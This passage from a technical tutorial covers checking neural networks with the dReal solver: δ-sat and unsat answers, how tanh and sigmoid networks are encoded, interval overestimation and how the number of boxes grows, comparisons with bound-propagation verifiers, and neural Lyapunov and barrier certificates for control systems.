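Strengthening the query to N(x) ≥ c + ε weakens the unsat answer, which now proves only that N stays below c + ε. Suppose c = 0.30, ε = 0.002 and δ = 0.001, and the maximum of N is about 0.30028. The strengthened query is N(x) ≥ 0.302, and its δ-weakening is N(x) ≥ 0.301. Neither has a solution, so the solver must return unsat, even though N exceeds 0.30. With ε = 0.0002 and δ = 0.0001, the query N(x) ≥ 0.3002 has solutions, so the solver must return δ-sat, and N is at least 0.3001 at every point it can return.

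If the formula has a variable for each neuron, ε must exceed the accumulated slack S instead of δ. In the version of N with h₁ and h₂, strengthening by 0.002 with δ = 0.001 still permits an input whose true output is only 0.30 + 0.002 − 0.003 = 0.299. Strengthening the neurons' equations as well would not help, because a strengthened equation has no solutions, so the answer would be unsat for every network whenever δ is below ε. For the three-layer tanh network with S = 156δ, the default tolerance would require an ε above 0.156, and the query could miss violations of nearly that size. In that case, it is better to lower δ first or to write the network as a single nested term, if the solver can handle it.

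Running both the original and the strengthened query combines their advantages:

- If N(x) ≥ c gives unsat, the property is proved.
- If N(x) ≥ c + ε gives δ-sat, the returned input is a true counterexample.
- If N(x) ≥ c gives δ-sat and N(x) ≥ c + ε gives unsat, the maximum of N is at least c − S and less than c + ε.

For N itself with c = 0.30, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.002, the result must be the last one, which places the maximum between 0.299 and 0.302. The property may hold by at most 0.001 or fail by less than 0.002. Repeating both queries with smaller values of δ and ε eventually settles whether it holds, unless the maximum is exactly c.

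## Encoding sigmoid and tanh networks, and what limits their size

dReal has no input format for neural networks, so the user or a script has to write the network out as a formula. The same network can take several forms. They all have the same solutions in exact arithmetic, but some need far more boxes than others.

### Writing the activation functions

dReal has a built-in tanh but the sigmoid has to be written with exp. The textbook form e^z/(1 + e^z) contains z twice, so it suffers from the dependency problem. For z in [−1, 1], its natural interval extension is [0.099, 1.987], although the sigmoid's true range there is [0.269, 0.731]. The equivalent forms 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and ½ + ½ tanh(z/2) contain z once and give the true range.

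Certificates also need the slopes of the activation functions. If h = σ(z), the slope of the sigmoid is h(1 − h). For h in [0.269, 0.731], interval arithmetic on this formula gives [0.072, 0.534], while rewriting it as ¼ − (h − ½)² gives the exact range, [0.197, 0.25]. If h = tanh(z), the slope is 1 − h². Interval arithmetic gives its exact range if h² is encoded as a square rather than as the product h·h, whose interval can include negative numbers.

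### Three ways to write a two-input network

The function

P(x₁, x₂) = tanh(x₁ + x₂) − tanh(x₁/2 + x₂/2)

is a tanh network with two inputs and two hidden neurons. It equals N(x₁ + x₂), where N is the one-input network from the earlier sections. On the square [0, 1] × [0, 1] the sum runs from 0 to 2, so the maximum of P is again about 0.30028. P reaches it along the whole line x₁ + x₂ ≈ 1.061. The following Python program asks in three ways whether P can reach 0.31.

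```python
from dreal import *

x1, x2 = Variable("x1"), Variable("x2")
h1, h2, s = Variable("h1"), Variable("h2"), Variable("s")
inputs = And(0 <= x1, x1 <= 1, 0 <= x2, x2 <= 1)

nested = And(inputs,
    tanh(x1 + x2) - tanh(0.5*x1 + 0.5*x2) >= 0.31)

neurons = And(inputs, -1 <= h1, h1 <= 1, -1 <= h2, h2 <= 1,
    h1 == tanh(x1 + x2),
    h2 == tanh(0.5*x1 + 0.5*x2),
    h1 - h2 >= 0.31)

shared = And(inputs, 0 <= s, s <= 2,
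    s == x1 + x2,
    tanh(s) - tanh(0.5*s) >= 0.31)

for query in (nested, neurons, shared):
    print(CheckSatisfiability(query, 0.001))
```

The call returns None for unsat and a box for δ-sat. The queries differ in how much HC4, the forward-backward contractor, can narrow the search box before the solver has to split it.

| Form | Variables | Effect of HC4 on the whole square |
|---|---|---|
| nested | 2 | removes nothing |
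| neurons | 4 | narrows h₁ to [0.31, 0.964] and h₂ to [0, 0.654], but not the inputs |
| shared | 3 | empties the box in twelve passes |

In the nested form, the backward pass narrows x₁ + x₂ to [0.321, 1.565]. For every x₁ in [0, 1], some x₂ in [0, 1] gives a sum in that range, and vice versa, so neither input's interval shrinks. HC4 stores intervals only for variables, so it discards the sum's new bounds and the next pass starts again from [0, 2]. When the sum has its own variable s, HC4 keeps the new bounds, and the contraction continues exactly as it did for N.

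This trick works because both neurons depend on the same sum. A script that gives every weighted sum its own variable would create z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁/2 + x₂/2, and HC4 would stall again because no single equation links z₁ to z₂. dReal's optional polytope contractor could find the link, since the two equations together imply z₁ = 2z₂. In a trained network, the neurons' weight vectors are seldom multiples of each other, so the solver has to split.

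### Nesting or naming in larger networks

For a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, the nested form has only two variables, but each input occurs 64 × 64 = 4,096 times because every second-layer neuron contains all 64 first-layer neurons. A third layer of 64 would raise this to 262,144. A solver that detects repeated subexpressions can avoid evaluating each copy, but the intervals from its forward pass are just as wide as they would be without this saving.

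Giving each neuron its own variable produces 130 variables and a formula whose size grows only with the number of weights. The second layer's constraints also share the first layer's variables, so if one constraint narrows the interval for a first-layer neuron's output, the other 63 use the narrower interval. In the nested form, the backward pass may narrow each copy of that neuron separately.

The drawback of naming neurons is that the solver can split any of the 130 variables, rather than only the two inputs as in the nested form. A rule that prefers the widest interval will often pick a neuron, because a tanh output can range over an interval of width 2 while the input box may be much smaller. Once the inputs are narrow, contraction narrows every neuron, but a narrow interval for one neuron still leaves a whole strip of inputs. In the example, splitting h₁ at 0.48 divides the square along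 the diagonal line x₁ + x₂ ≈ 0.52, which axis-aligned boxes approximate poorly. Naming neurons also adds slack to δ-sat answers.

### Gradient conditions repeat every input

Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates require a bound on ∇V(x)·f(x), so the formula has to contain the network's gradient as well as the network. By the chain rule, a network V with L hidden layers and output weights a has the gradient

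∇V(x) = a·D_L·A_L ⋯ D₁·A₁,

where Aₖ is the weight matrix of layer k and Dₖ is a diagonal matrix with the slopes of that layer's activation functions. The slopes depend on x through all the earlier layers.

With two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, V contains each input 4,096 times in the nested form. A partial derivative of V contains each input 8,192 times, half in the slopes of the second layer and half in those of the first. The Lyapunov condition adds up one partial derivative for each state variable, so with two state variables it contains each input 16,384 times. The dynamics f add more occurrences, especially if they include a neural controller.

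On [0.5, 0.6], the natural interval extension of N is about 0.121 wide, about 4 times the width of N's true range, 0.029. The overestimate is larger for N′(x)·f(x), the rate at which N changes under the earlier system f(x) = x − 2 tanh(x). Its true range is about [−0.134, −0.120], but interval arithmetic gives [−0.189, −0.078], which is about 8 times as wide.

### How the overestimate grows from layer to layer

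For a small box, the width of a neuron's interval is roughly its slope times the sum of the incoming widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. If the network has one input and the box has width w, interval arithmetic therefore gives an output of width about

|a|·D_L·|A_L| ⋯ D₁·|A₁|·w,

where |A| is A with every weight replaced by its absolute value. The true width is about |a·D_L·A_L ⋯ D₁·A₁|·w. In the true width, positive and negative contributions cancel. Interval arithmetic adds them up.

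To see two layers at work, feed N into a second pair of neurons:

y = tanh(2N(x)) − tanh(N(x)).

Near x = 0.5, the two neurons of the first layer have slopes of 0.786 and 0.470 with respect to x. The slope of N is their difference, 0.316, but the interval for N widens at the rate of their sum, 1.256, so it is 4.0 times too wide after one layer. In the second layer, the two terms change at rates of 1.665 and 0.954 with respect to N. The true rate is 0.711, but the interval widens at a rate of 2.620, which is 3.7 times as fast. The two factors multiply, so the interval for y is about 14.6 times too wide.

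Near the peak of N, the interval for y overestimates its variation by a much larger factor because the true slope is zero there. For a box of width 0.01 centred on the peak, the interval is about 0.018 wide, while y actually varies by about 0.000003.

Wide layers have more terms that can cancel. Suppose a neuron has 64 incoming weights drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/8. If each input rises or falls by w at random, the weighted sum typically changes by about w. The absolute weights add up to about 6.4, so interval arithmetic allows for a change of up to 6.4w. If the neurons have slopes near 1, interval arithmetic overestimates a typical change by a factor of about 40 after two such layers and about 260 after three. Saturated neurons reduce both the true change and the interval, and trained weights are not random, so these figures only suggest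 the order of magnitude.

A sigmoid's slope is at most ¼, so intervals grow more slowly through a sigmoid network than through a tanh network with the same weights. However, σ(z) = ½ + ½ tanh(z/2), so a sigmoid network needs larger weights to compute the same function as a tanh network, which largely removes the advantage.

### More inputs multiply the number of boxes

Splitting the box can overcome any of these overestimates, because they shrink as the box does. The amount of computation depends on how many boxes it takes to cover the part of the input space where the property holds by only a small margin.

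The search that prunes only by evaluating N needed 67 boxes to prove the bound 0.31 for the one-input network. The same search needed 5,377 boxes for P, splitting the longer side of each rectangle. P reaches its maximum along a line instead of at a single point, so the search has to cover the whole line with small boxes. Near that line, it can discard a box only if x₁ + x₂ varies by less than about 0.025 within the box.

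With d inputs that each run from 0 to 2/d, the network N(x₁ + … + x_d) still has a maximum of 0.30028. The boxes must be narrower than 0.025/d, which again means about 80 boxes along each axis. Each additional input therefore multiplies the number of boxes by about 80, so a two-neuron network with four inputs needs tens of millions of boxes.

HC4 helps less as the dimension d rises. It narrows x₁ by ruling out values that would need an impossible contribution from the other inputs, which works only if the combined width of those inputs is below about 0.025. The boxes can therefore be 0.025/(d − 1) wide, compared with 0.025/d for evaluation alone. For d = 1, there are no other inputs, so HC4 needs only one box. For d = 2, the boxes can be twice as wide, and for d = 8 only about 14% wider.

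Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, prove general bounds on the number of boxes for their own verifier, which also splits the input space. It checks that a function Φ is nonnegative on a box by bounding Φ from below. The simplest bound uses the value at the midpoint and a limit K on the slope. In n dimensions, the search then examines at most on the order of

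(√n·K·c / 2δ)ⁿ · vol

boxes, where vol is the volume of the starting box, δ is the required accuracy and c is the ratio of its longest to its shortest side, or 2 if that is larger. If the bound also uses the gradient at the midpoint and a limit H on the second derivatives, the count becomes

(n·H·c² / 4δ)^(n/2) · vol.

For a cube with sides of length 1, K = H = 1 and δ = 0.001, the formulas give the following values.

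| Inputs | Slope limit only | With the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10⁶ | 2 × 10³ |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10⁷ |
| 8 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁵ |

These are worst cases in which the search never stops early. Using the gradient halves the exponent of 1/δ, but the growth with dimension is still exponential.

### Small margins and clusters of boxes

When a property is true, the number of boxes depends on the margin by which it holds. The solver keeps a box near the peak of N as long as the overestimate, about 0.38 times the box's width w, exceeds the gap between N and the bound. N falls away from its peak quadratically, so for a tiny margin the remaining boxes fill a region around the peak whose width is proportional to √w. The number of boxes in this region is proportional to √w/w = 1/√w, so each round of splitting leaves more boxes than the last until they are narrow enough for the margin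 to exceed the overestimate.

Lowering the bound from 0.31 to 0.301 cuts the margin from 0.0097 to about 0.0007. The one-input search then needs around 270 boxes instead of 67. For P, the cluster extends along the whole line, and the number of boxes rises from 5,377 to nearly 300,000.

With bounds that use derivatives, the overestimate shrinks with w² instead of w, where w is the box width. The surviving region near an isolated peak then shrinks in proportion to w, so the number of boxes in the cluster stays about the same from one round to the next. These bounds cannot remove the cluster altogether, and the number of boxes in it still grows exponentially with the dimension.

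*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in its verifier, which divides the state space into triangles or their higher-dimensional counterparts. The mesh was finest where the barrier function or its decrease condition came close to zero and stayed coarse elsewhere. For a barrier certificate, these regions include the boundary between safe and unsafe states, so a larger state space usually means a larger cluster of small cells.

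### Linear bounds preserve cancellation

Vertovec and colleagues use linear bound propagation, which encloses each activation function between two straight lines instead of two constants. Substituting these lines layer by layer gives lower and upper bounds on the output that are linear in the input. When two neurons respond to an input in opposite ways, the slopes of their lines can cancel.

On [0.8, 1.3], for example, the tangent at the midpoint bounds tanh(x) from above:

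tanh(x) ≤ 0.782 + 0.389(x − 1.05).

The chord between the endpoints has a slope of 0.383 and bounds tanh(x/2) from below. The difference between the two lines rises only from 0.305 to 0.307, which proves N < 0.31 on the whole interval. Interval evaluation gives an upper bound of 0.482 there and needs boxes about 20 times narrower near the peak to prove the same result. With several inputs, the linear bounds allow wider boxes along every axis.

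For barrier functions, Vertovec and colleagues extend the method to gradients. They put linear bounds on the slope of each activation function and then multiply the layers' matrices together, starting from the output. A product of two bounded quantities u and v is not linear, so they use McCormick's inequality. If u ≥ u₀ and v ≥ v₀, then (u − u₀)(v − v₀) ≥ 0, and therefore

uv ≥ u₀·v + v₀·u − u₀·v₀.

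They treat the product of the gradient and f in the same way, after replacing f with a first-order Taylor expansion and a bound on its error. If the final linear bound cannot determine whether the condition holds in a region, the verifier splits the region along its longest edge. A GPU computes the bounds for many regions at once.

Wei and colleagues use Taylor expansions of Φ up to second order. They train networks whose slope cannot exceed a chosen limit and derive bounds on the second and third derivatives from the weights. These bounds grow only linearly and quadratically with the number of layers.

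### Sizes and running times

Both papers ran dReal on trained tanh networks for comparison. The hidden layers listed in the table are those of the certificate V. The last column gives the runtime of each paper's own verifier, on a GPU for Vertovec and colleagues and on a CPU for Wei and colleagues.

| Study and system | Inputs | Hidden layers | Condition | δ | dReal | Own verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
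| Vertovec and colleagues | 2 to 4 | 64, 64 | barrier | not given | 635 s | 1.7 s |
| same | 2 to 4 | 64, 64 | barrier | not given | 1,820 s | 5.8 s |
| same | 2 to 4 | 64, 64 | barrier | not given | timeout | 25 s |
| same | 2 to 4 | 128, 256, 128 | barrier | not given | timeout | 145 s |
| Wei and colleagues, pendulum | 2 | 128 | V > 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.06 s | 0.03 s |
| pendulum | 2 | 128 | V decreases | 10⁻⁶ | about 989 s in two runs, over 1 h in two | 0.79 s |
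| pendulum | 2 | 128, 128 | V > 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 55 s | 0.04 s |
| pendulum | 2 | 128, 128, 128 | V > 0 | 10⁻⁶ | over 1 h | 0.05 s |
| unicycle | 2 | 128 | V decreases | 10⁻⁶ | 3.8 s | 1.5 s |
| third-order system | 3 | 128 | V > 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 33 s | 0.04 s |
| third-order system | 3 | 128 | V decreases | 10⁻⁶ | about 107 s in one run, over 1 h in three | 1.7 s |
| cart and pole | 4 | 128 | V > 0 | 10⁻⁶ | over 1 h | 0.57 s |
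| cart and pole | 4 | 128 | V decreases | 10⁻⁶ | over 4 h | 89 s |
| quadrotor in a plane | 6 | 128 | V > 0 | 10⁻⁶ | over 1 h | 6.9 s |
| robot arm | 8 | 128 | V > 0 | 10⁻⁶ | over 1 h | 153 s |

dReal handles a wide single layer quickly when there are two inputs and the condition involves only V. Adding a second layer of 128 units to the pendulum's network raised the time from 0.06 to 55 seconds, and with a third layer dReal didn't finish within an hour. Requiring V to decrease had a larger effect than adding the second layer. The repetition in gradient conditions may be one reason, but the decrease condition also includes the dynamics, a neural controller and a bound on disturbances. For the unicycle and the third-order system, dReal ran out of memory on this condition once V had a second hidden layer.

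When the network had one hidden layer, dReal proved V > 0 for the systems with two and three inputs but for none with four or more. The systems also differ in their dynamics, the size of the input box and how close to the equilibrium the condition has to hold, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of input dimension.

The small δ probably does not cause dReal's timeouts, because lowering δ adds no boxes to the proof of a property that holds with a margin.

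### What the comparisons hold equal

Vertovec and colleagues tested both verifiers on identically trained networks, using one computer with an Intel i7-6700K processor and an NVIDIA GTX 1060 graphics card. Their method was about 380 times faster than dReal on the first network in the table and 310 times faster on the second. These speedups come from both better bounds and more suitable hardware, because their method used the graphics card and dReal cannot. The paper does not give the time limit for dReal.

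Wei and colleagues also ran their verifier without a graphics card, which helps separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the hardware. On an Intel i9-13900K, the verifier took 0.04 seconds to prove V > 0 for the pendulum's network with two hidden layers, about 1,400 times faster than dReal. Using an RTX 4090 graphics card increased the time for this small problem to about 0.3 seconds. The card helped only on larger problems, such as the decrease condition for the cart and pole, where it cut the time from 89 to 13 seconds. Most of the advantage over dReal on the small problems must therefore come from the algorithm.

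Wei and colleagues say dReal is slow partly because it uses function values but not derivatives. This describes the forward-backward contractor, but the optional polytope contractor does build linear relaxations. Their verifier also relies on networks with a built-in slope limit and on derivative bounds worked out for that architecture. dReal lacks this information because it treats a network like any other formula.

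A positive answer from the verifier of Wei and colleagues is also slightly weaker than dReal's unsat, which proves the property with no tolerance. The verifier can report success once its lower and upper bounds on the minimum of Φ are within δ of each other, which proves only that Φ is at least −δ. The difference is tiny when δ = 10⁻⁶.

Wei and colleagues also tested α,β-CROWN, an established verifier based on linear bound propagation. It proved V > 0 for all six systems, in about 1 to 14 seconds. It proved the decrease condition only for the pendulum, in 4 to 9 seconds. For the other systems, it failed with invalid numbers in its bounds or with an internal error. Because α,β-CROWN accepts only linear constraints on the inputs, Wei and colleagues replaced the balls around the equilibrium with boxes, which made the verification easier.

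The faster methods are still limited by dimension. The GPU version of Wei and colleagues' verifier took about 8 minutes to check the decrease condition for the quadrotor and 9.5 hours for the robot arm, with a single hidden layer in both cases. Vertovec and colleagues' longest run took 36 minutes and examined more than three million regions for a network with two layers of 64 neurons. That run included a choice of control inputs, and the paper has no dReal result for it.

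### The verification competition

Researchers compare general network verifiers every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Neither dReal nor any other interval-constraint solver took part in 2025 or 2026. α,β-CROWN ranked first of seven tools in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and first of thirteen in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

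Agate, a new tool that combines interval bounds with splitting of the input box, had the search method closest to dReal's. It came last in 2026, but its developer blames this partly on a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples, so the ranking is weak evidence about the method. NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026, is built like an SMT solver, as dReal is, and uses clause learning from SAT solving, but its theory solver computes bounds designed for neural networks.

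The benchmarks explain much of dReal's absence. Many contain image classifiers with thousands of inputs, and the largest network has 138 million parameters. Most of the networks use ReLU. The few small control problems, including a set of neural certificates with two to six inputs, also use ReLU. The Lyapunov benchmark replaces the quadrotor's dynamics with a small ReLU network so that no trigonometric functions remain.

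The organisers run all tools on cloud computers of equal cost, and each team chooses between machines with and without a graphics card. Each instance has a time limit, and a wrong answer loses 15 times as many points as a correct one earns. In 2026, the organisers tightened the rules for counterexamples. Earlier competitions allowed a counterexample to violate the constraints by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same instance could both count as correct. Now the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. If the network's output misses the required violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers no longer use that counterexample to penalise a tool that claims a proof.

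## Neural Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates checked with dReal

A network trained as a Lyapunov function can satisfy the Lyapunov conditions at every sampled state and still violate them between samples. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) uses dReal to search for these violations and adds any it finds to the training data.

### The learner and the falsifier

The method trains a controller u and a Lyapunov function V together. V is a two-layer tanh network with random initial weights. V must be smooth because the decrease condition contains its gradient. The controller is nearly always linear and starts as a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard controller based on a linear approximation of the system near its equilibrium.

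Let V̇(x) stand for ∇V(x)·f(x), the rate at which V changes along a trajectory. The procedure is a loop:

1. The learner adjusts the weights of V and u by gradient descent to reduce the loss
   (1/N) Σ [max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, V̇(xᵢ))] + V(0)²
   over N sampled states xᵢ.
2. The falsifier, dReal, searches the domain D for a state with
   x₁² + … + xₙ² ≥ ε and (V(x) ≤ 0 or V̇(x) ≥ 0).
3. If the answer is δ-sat, the returned states join the samples and the loop goes back to step 1.
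4. If the answer is unsat, the loop stops and the current V and u are the result.

The constant ε keeps the search away from the equilibrium, where the conditions hold only with equality.

Every true Lyapunov function has zero loss, but so does the function that is zero everywhere, so a low loss does not prove that a candidate V is a Lyapunov function. dReal would reject the zero function immediately, since V(x) ≤ 0 at every state. An optional term in the loss controls how fast V grows with distance from the equilibrium, which can enlarge the region of attraction.

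### What the experiments certified

Chang and colleagues ran the loop with ε = 0.25 and δ = 0.01, then rechecked the results with a smaller ε. The times in the table are apparently in seconds.

| System | State variables | Learning | dReal | Final ε | Domain of V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 25.5 | 0.6 | 0.04 | ‖x‖ ≤ 6 |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 36.3 | 0.2 | 0.01 | ‖x‖ ≤ 0.8 |
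| Ducted fan (hovering aircraft) | 6 | 1,455 | 51 | 0.01 | not stated |
| Balancing robot with two links | 4 | 6,000 | 458 | 0.01 | ‖x‖ ≤ 0.5 |

The query excludes a ball of radius √ε, but the pseudocode gives the radius as ε. If the radius were √ε, ε = 0.25 would exclude all of the two-link robot's domain except its outer surface, so the experiments probably used ε as the radius.

For the fan and the balancing robots, Chang and colleagues slightly relaxed the conditions after training converged, to avoid numerical problems in dReal. The unsat answers therefore prove only the relaxed conditions. If the relaxation allowed V̇ to be slightly positive, for example, V could rise in some places and the stability argument would fail there. The relaxation may also partly explain why dReal handled six state variables here but timed out with four in the tests by Wei and colleagues.

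Chang and colleagues report regions of attraction 300% to 600% larger than those of LQR. For the pendulum, they also compare their Lyapunov function with a polynomial one from sum-of-squares programming, which proves that a polynomial is nonnegative by writing it as a sum of squares. The polynomial function's region is an ellipse with diameters of 1.75 and 1.2. This function passed dReal's full check, yet the paper shows many trajectories leaving the ellipse. Trajectories cannot leave a sublevel set on which V decreases, so either the ellipse is not such a set or the trajectories come from a different controller.

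### Why a verified ball is not a region of attraction

The pendulum's V satisfies the conditions on the domain ‖x‖ ≤ 6, apart from the excluded ball. The region of attraction that V certifies is smaller. Chang and colleagues define it as a sublevel set, all states with V(x) ≤ β, that lies entirely inside the domain. This restriction is needed because V can decrease along a trajectory that leaves the domain, and the conditions have not been checked outside it.

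The difference can be enormous. Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, certify the system

ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y

on a circle of radius 100, using a network with two neurons and the activation function z². Such a network computes a quadratic function. Take V = ax² + by², for which

V̇ = 2ax²(y − 1) − 2by².

At y = 2, V̇ is negative only if b > ax²/4. The circle contains a point with y = 2 and x² = 9,996, so b must be more than 2,499 times a. The sublevel sets are therefore ellipses about 50 times as long as they are high. The largest one that fits inside the circle reaches x = 100 but only y ≈ 2, and covers 2% of the circle's area. Adding an xy term cannot raise this share, because the system behaves the same way for x and −x.

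The trajectory from (70, 70) starts inside the circle. Its x coordinate grows to e⁶⁹, about 10³⁰, before the trajectory turns back towards the equilibrium. V decreases while the trajectory is inside the circle, as the certificate guarantees.

*Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2020) gives a general estimate. Suppose that, on a ball of radius γ,

k₁²‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ k₂²‖x‖² and V̇(x) ≤ −2k₃V(x)

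for positive constants k₁, k₂ and k₃. Trajectories that start within k₁γ/k₂ of the equilibrium then converge to it exponentially. In the example, k₂ is about 50 times k₁, so a ball of radius 100 guarantees convergence only from within a distance of 2.

dReal can also check whether a sublevel set fits inside the domain. The query asks for a point on the domain's boundary with V(x) ≤ β. An unsat answer proves that no trajectory can leave the domain from the part of the sublevel set inside it.

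### Why the conditions fail at the equilibrium

The system ẋ = x − 2 tanh(x) from the first section has the Lyapunov function V(x) = x², which changes at the rate V̇ = 2x(x − 2 tanh(x)). Near zero, V̇ is approximately −2x². With δ = 0.001, the weakened condition V(x) ≤ δ holds for |x| up to about 0.032, and V̇(x) ≥ −δ holds for |x| up to about 0.022. Lowering δ to 0.000001 shrinks both ranges by a factor of about 32 but cannot remove them.

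The same happens for every Lyapunov function, because V and V̇ are both zero at the equilibrium and continuous around it. Adding the constraint x ≠ 0, written as x² > 0, doesn't help because its δ-weakening, x² > −δ, is always true. The original query has no solution, so unsat would also be correct by the definition of δ-completeness. However, the equilibrium satisfies V̇ ≥ 0, so a contractor for this inequality can't remove it, and the search ends with δ-sat at a tiny box next to the equilibrium.

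Trained networks have a second problem that exact arithmetic would not solve. The minimum of V must be exactly at the equilibrium, but training normally places it slightly to one side. Suppose the equilibrium is at zero and training produces V(x) = (x − 0.01)² instead of x². Between 0 and 0.01, the system moves left towards zero, so V rises. These states are real violations, so V isn't a Lyapunov function, even if it is useful elsewhere.

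### Leaving out a small ball

Chang and colleagues exclude a ball around the equilibrium and describe disturbances within it as physically insignificant. Outside the ball, V can stay above zero and V̇ below zero by a fixed margin. For V = x² on the interval [−1.9, 1.9], excluding |x| < 0.05 leaves V at least 0.0025 and V̇ at most −0.0049, so a δ-complete solver must return unsat for any δ below 0.0025.

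This is a weaker result than stability at the equilibrium. If a sublevel set of V lies inside D and contains the ball, every trajectory that starts in it reaches the ball in finite time, because V decreases outside the ball at a rate bounded below by a positive constant. The check does not establish how trajectories behave inside the ball. For example, the system ẋ = x − 10,000x³ passes with V = x² if we exclude |x| < 0.02, yet its equilibrium at zero is unstable, and nonzero trajectories settle at 0.01 or −0.01.

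A trajectory can also leave the ball after entering it. It then stays in the set where V(x) ≤ m, where m is the largest value of V in the ball, but this set may extend much further out. For V = x² + 25y² and a ball of radius 0.1, m is 0.25 and the set extends to x = 0.5. *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations* proves that a closed set can be stable only if no trajectory that starts in it leaves, and the check does not establish this for the ball.

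Abate and colleagues call the result practical stability. The choice of ε leaves the stability guarantees unaffected only for states outside the ball, although Chang and colleagues state the claim without this restriction. If a robot has to hold a position to within a millimetre, the user needs a bound on how far it can drift after its state enters the ball.

### Lyapunov conditions with room for error

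Another approach is to change the definition of stability so that a numerical solver can establish it. Gao, Kong and Clarke (2014), in *Revisiting the Complexity of Stability of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, took a step toward this by proving that bounded stability problems are generally decidable up to a tolerance δ.

A later notion, ε-stability, puts the tolerance into the property itself. Ordinary stability requires that, for every distance τ > 0, trajectories starting close enough to the equilibrium stay within τ of it. A system is ε-stable if this holds for every τ ≥ ε. Trajectories may behave in any way within distance ε of the equilibrium, including oscillating.

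A function V is an ε-Lyapunov function if there are a smaller radius ε′ < ε and positive numbers α, β and γ, with β < α, such that

- V(x) ≥ α at every state in D at least ε from the equilibrium,
- V(x) ≤ β at every state less than ε′ from it,
- V̇(x) ≤ −γ at every state in D at least ε′ from it.

To get from the inner ball to the outside of the larger one, a trajectory would have to cross the shell between them, and V would have to rise from at most β to at least α. But V decreases everywhere in the shell, so trajectories that start in the inner ball never leave the larger one. This limits how far a trajectory can drift, which simply excluding a ball does not.

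V no longer has to be zero at the equilibrium or have its minimum there. For example, V(x) = (x − 0.01)², which has its minimum at 0.01, meets the conditions for ẋ = x − 2 tanh(x) on [−1.9, 1.9] with ε = 0.05 and ε′ = 0.02. V is at least 0.0016 where |x| ≥ 0.05 and at most 0.0009 where |x| ≤ 0.02, and V̇ is at most −0.00039 where |x| ≥ 0.02. With α = 0.0015, β = 0.001 and γ = 0.00025, each condition has a margin of about 0.0001, so dReal is guaranteed to be able to prove all three with δ = 0.00005. Every trajectory starting between −1.88 and 1.9 therefore eventually comes within 0.02 of zero and stays within 0.05 from then on.

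If V meets these conditions on a bounded domain, any δ-complete solver can confirm them when δ is small enough. α, β and γ follow from the largest and smallest values of V and V̇ on the balls and the rest of D, so finding them doesn't require a solver for exists-forall formulas. Only ε′ requires a search, and trying successively smaller values is enough. dReal has verified such conditions for a polynomial function and a Van der Pol oscillator with ε = 10⁻¹².

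### A quadratic function near the equilibrium

*Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Meng et al., 2023) proves full asymptotic stability with dReal, using a quadratic function near the equilibrium and a neural network everywhere else.

They write the system as ẋ = Ax + g(x), where A is the matrix of derivatives of f at the equilibrium and g contains the nonlinear remainder. If the linear part is stable, the equation PA + AᵀP = −Q has a positive definite solution P for any positive definite matrix Q. For V(x) = xᵀPx,

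V̇(x) = −xᵀQx + 2xᵀPg(x).

The first term is at most −λ‖x‖², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Q. It is therefore enough to choose some r < λ and prove

2xᵀPg(x) ≤ r‖x‖² whenever xᵀPx ≤ c.

Both sides are zero at the equilibrium, so dReal cannot prove this inequality directly. Since g(0) = 0, however, the mean value theorem bounds the left side by ‖x‖² times twice the largest norm of P·Dg along the line from 0 to x, where Dg is the matrix of derivatives of g. After dividing by ‖x‖², the new condition is

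2‖P·Dg(x)‖ ≤ r whenever xᵀPx ≤ c.

Checking the condition at each x separately is enough, because the ellipsoid also contains the line segment from 0 to x. Dg is zero at the equilibrium, so the condition now holds there with a margin of r. For any positive r, the condition holds with some margin when c is small enough.

In the one-dimensional example, A = −1 and g(x) = 2x − 2 tanh(x). With Q = 1, P is 1/2 and the condition becomes 2 tanh²(x) ≤ r. For r = 0.9999, it holds for all |x| ≤ 0.88. If the query covers only |x| ≤ 0.85, the left side is at most 0.956 and dReal must return unsat for any δ below 0.04. The true region of attraction extends to |x| = 1.915, so the rewritten inequality covers less than half of it.

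A network can recover most of what this step gives up. Let W be the trained network and X the box on which it was trained. dReal proves two statements about the states in X:

- if c₁ ≤ W(x) ≤ c₂, then Ẇ(x) ≤ −ε,
- if W(x) ≤ c₁, then xᵀPx ≤ c.

Here ε is a small positive rate, not a radius. If the set W(x) ≤ c₂ also does not touch the boundary of X, then W guarantees that every trajectory starting in this set enters the ellipsoid, and the quadratic function guarantees that it then converges to the equilibrium. W need not satisfy any Lyapunov condition near the equilibrium, where trained networks are unreliable.

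Liu and colleagues train W to satisfy Zubov's equation in order to make the certified set large. The equation's solution rises from 0 at the equilibrium to 1 at the edge of the domain of attraction, which is the largest region of attraction. They tested the method on a reversed Van der Pol oscillator, running dReal on a laptop. They trained each network in the table on the equation at 90,000 points and on the results of 900 simulations.

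| Hidden layers | Parameters | dReal time | Verified share of the domain of attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 151 | 31 s | 87.5% |
| 30, 30 | 1,051 | 842 s | 94.2% |
| 10, 10, 10 | 261 | 24,533 s | 96.3% |

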